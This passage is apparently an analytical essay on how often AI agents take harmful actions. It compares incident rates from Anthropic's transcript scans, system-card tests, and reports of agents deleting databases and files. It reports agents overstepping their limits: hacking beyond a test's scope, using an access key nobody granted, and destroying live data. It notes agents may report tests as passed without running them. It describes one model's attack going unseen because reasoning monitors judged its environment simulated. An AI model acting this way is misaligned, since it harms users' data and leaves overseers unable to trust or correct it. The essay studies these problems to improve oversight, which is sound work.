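| 9 | 43 runs of Mythos 5 at the institute | 21% |
| 6 (the first three incidents) | about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts that might have had internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
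| 7 (all four incidents) | 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 (all four incidents) | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |

The first rate is about 14 million times the last. This is partly because the institute's nine runs include any action outside the scope of the test, while Anthropic's seven involved break-ins. But most of the gap arises because nearly all of the 481 million transcripts come from work in which the model had no reason to attack anyone, or no connection through which to do it.

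None of these rates predicts how Mythos 5 would behave in an office. The 21% comes closest to measuring what the model tends to do, but it applies only to a model with hacking instructions, a live connection and no safeguards. It is also imprecise because it comes from 43 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%.

### Deleted databases and files

Incidents among ordinary users are more typical of everyday agent use, but the accounts are much less detailed, and most come from the person who lost the data.

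In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names the company as PocketOS and the underlying model as Claude Opus. In his account, the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning and used it to delete the live database, and the backups were also lost.

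The agent used a key that nobody had given it, which suggests a violation, but it may have assumed that a key in the project's own code was there for it to use. Its apology doesn't settle whether it knew it was breaking the rules, because a model may realize this only when someone asks. I would call the use of the key a probable violation and leave the deletion unclassified.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. If the account is right, the harm came from an error, because deleting a test copy would have been harmless. The developer had also given the agent unlimited permissions, so nothing blocked the deletion.

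Another probable error involved junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another folder. A program that deletes a junction carelessly can delete the contents of the folder it points to. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to this mistake. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and says the deletion took 103 seconds, but only that it "allegedly" happened. The cause suggests an error, since human programmers make the same mistake.

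Other reports are too vague to classify. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. The agent may have confused two folders or ignored an instruction to leave the season alone.

At least two of these accidents involved Claude models that were very capable by the standards of a year earlier. Greater capability evidently hasn't eliminated basic mistakes like confusing one file with another. But we can't tell whether such mistakes have become rarer per action, which is what the first prediction is about.

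### Rates across successive models

Developers' system cards are better for that purpose because they compare an old and a new model on the same tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives two such comparisons. On one test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a second test, set in the coding tool Claude Code, Mythos Preview was destructive in 18 to 25% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%.

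The second test used prefilling, in which researchers write the start of the model's response for it. If that opening already leaned towards a destructive step, the two results together suggest that Mythos Preview had become much less likely to begin acting destructively, but only moderately better at stopping once it had begun.

The same system card reports that, in actual use, Anthropic's monitors flagged attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are low, but 0.01% is still 100 responses per million, and the figures exclude anything the monitors missed.

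Progress has been uneven. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission and taken risky actions in coding tasks. Mythos Preview then did much better on tests of destructive behaviour. Anthropic found the later Mythos 5 to be an outlier for recklessness and biased reasoning, but Mythos 5.1 improved again. OpenAI's models also improved unevenly on the company's replayed tasks, with a setback at GPT-5.6 Sol.

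These rates have reversed direction as models improved, which suggests that each model's training matters more than its capability. If capability directly determined the rates, they should have moved in one direction. The reversals may also partly reflect changes in the tests, since developers add new ones after each embarrassing failure.

### How fast exposure is growing

A falling rate of harm reduces total harm only if it falls faster than agents' opportunities to cause harm grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so much of the increase came from chips that run agents more efficiently.

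If agents' opportunities grew at the same pace as this capacity, the growth would cancel a given improvement after:

**months = 12 × ln(old rate ÷ new rate) ÷ ln(4.6)**

| Old model → new model | Measured rate | Months until growth cancels the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Mythos Preview, destructive actions | 25.0% → 0.8% | 27 |
| Mythos 5 → Mythos 5.1, simulated copy of the PyPI attack | about 80% → about 30% | 8 |
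| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra, serious flags on replayed tasks | 0.135% → 0.063% | 6 |

On these assumptions, if the rate halves, total harm returns to its earlier level in about half a year. Developers release models more often than that, so total harm could still fall if every release halved the rate, but the reversals show that not every release does.

The calculation is rough. Capacity is an upper limit on use, and some of it sits idle or serves other purposes. The estimate also covers the whole world, while a single developer's share can grow much faster or shrink. Bad behaviour may fall by more or less in ordinary work than on a test designed to provoke it.

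Tasks are also getting longer, which gives an agent more chances to go wrong in each one. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that an agent can complete about half the time. Epoch AI finds that the time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. That would cut a doubling time of seven months to five.

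Nobody has a comparable index for permissions, but broad permissions recur in the accounts of lost data. The developer in the Opus 5 case had given it unlimited rights, the television company's agent could reach the production server, and most users whose home folders GPT-5.6 deleted had switched off the usual protections. Users may grant agents broader permissions because the agents have become more reliable. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it warned that its best-behaved model also carried the most risk.

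### What incident records leave out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has a reason to make the problem look large. The bigger difficulty is that we can't calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many tasks agents performed. The rate would be unacceptably high if the total were 10,000 tasks, but very low if it were 10 billion. Any missed cases would make the true rate higher.

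People certainly have missed some. The number of incidents that reach the public is:

**reported incidents = opportunities × probability of a hazardous action × share noticed × share made public**

Suppose reported incidents triple in a year in which opportunities for them grow 4.6-fold. If the share of incidents that someone notices and publishes doubles, the probability of an incident per opportunity has fallen by about two thirds (3 ÷ 9.2 = 0.33). If that share halves instead, the probability has risen by about 30% (3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.30). The same rise in reported incidents could therefore mean that agents became much safer or somewhat more dangerous.

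Companies mostly publish these cases voluntarily. Anthropic chose to describe its own, and Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches. Claude's frequent appearance in these stories may therefore reflect Anthropic's openness and the popularity of its coding tools as much as its models' behaviour.

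Whether anyone notices an incident also depends on the kind of harm. Users notice a missing database within minutes, but they may see no sign that an agent read a file it shouldn't have or reported a test as passed without running it. Incident records therefore overstate the share of dramatic deletions, many of which seem to be errors, and understate the share of hidden violations.

Anthropic's search shows that even a determined investigator can overlook serious cases. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. That scan relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant records and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents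 and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. The monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but they caught the others. The missed attack supports the prediction that more capable models' violations are harder to notice, much as supervisors notice less of the misconduct of more capable workers. But it is only one case, and the same monitors caught the internal research model, which was about as capable.

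Random audits would help more than longer lists of incidents. If people closely read n transcripts drawn at random from ordinary use and found no hazardous actions, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 ÷ n. For 30,000 transcripts, that limit would be about 1 in 10,000. Auditing a weaker and a stronger model on the same kind of work would allow a comparison that incident reports can't provide, although the readers would still have to recognise violations that the model's own account made sound reasonable.
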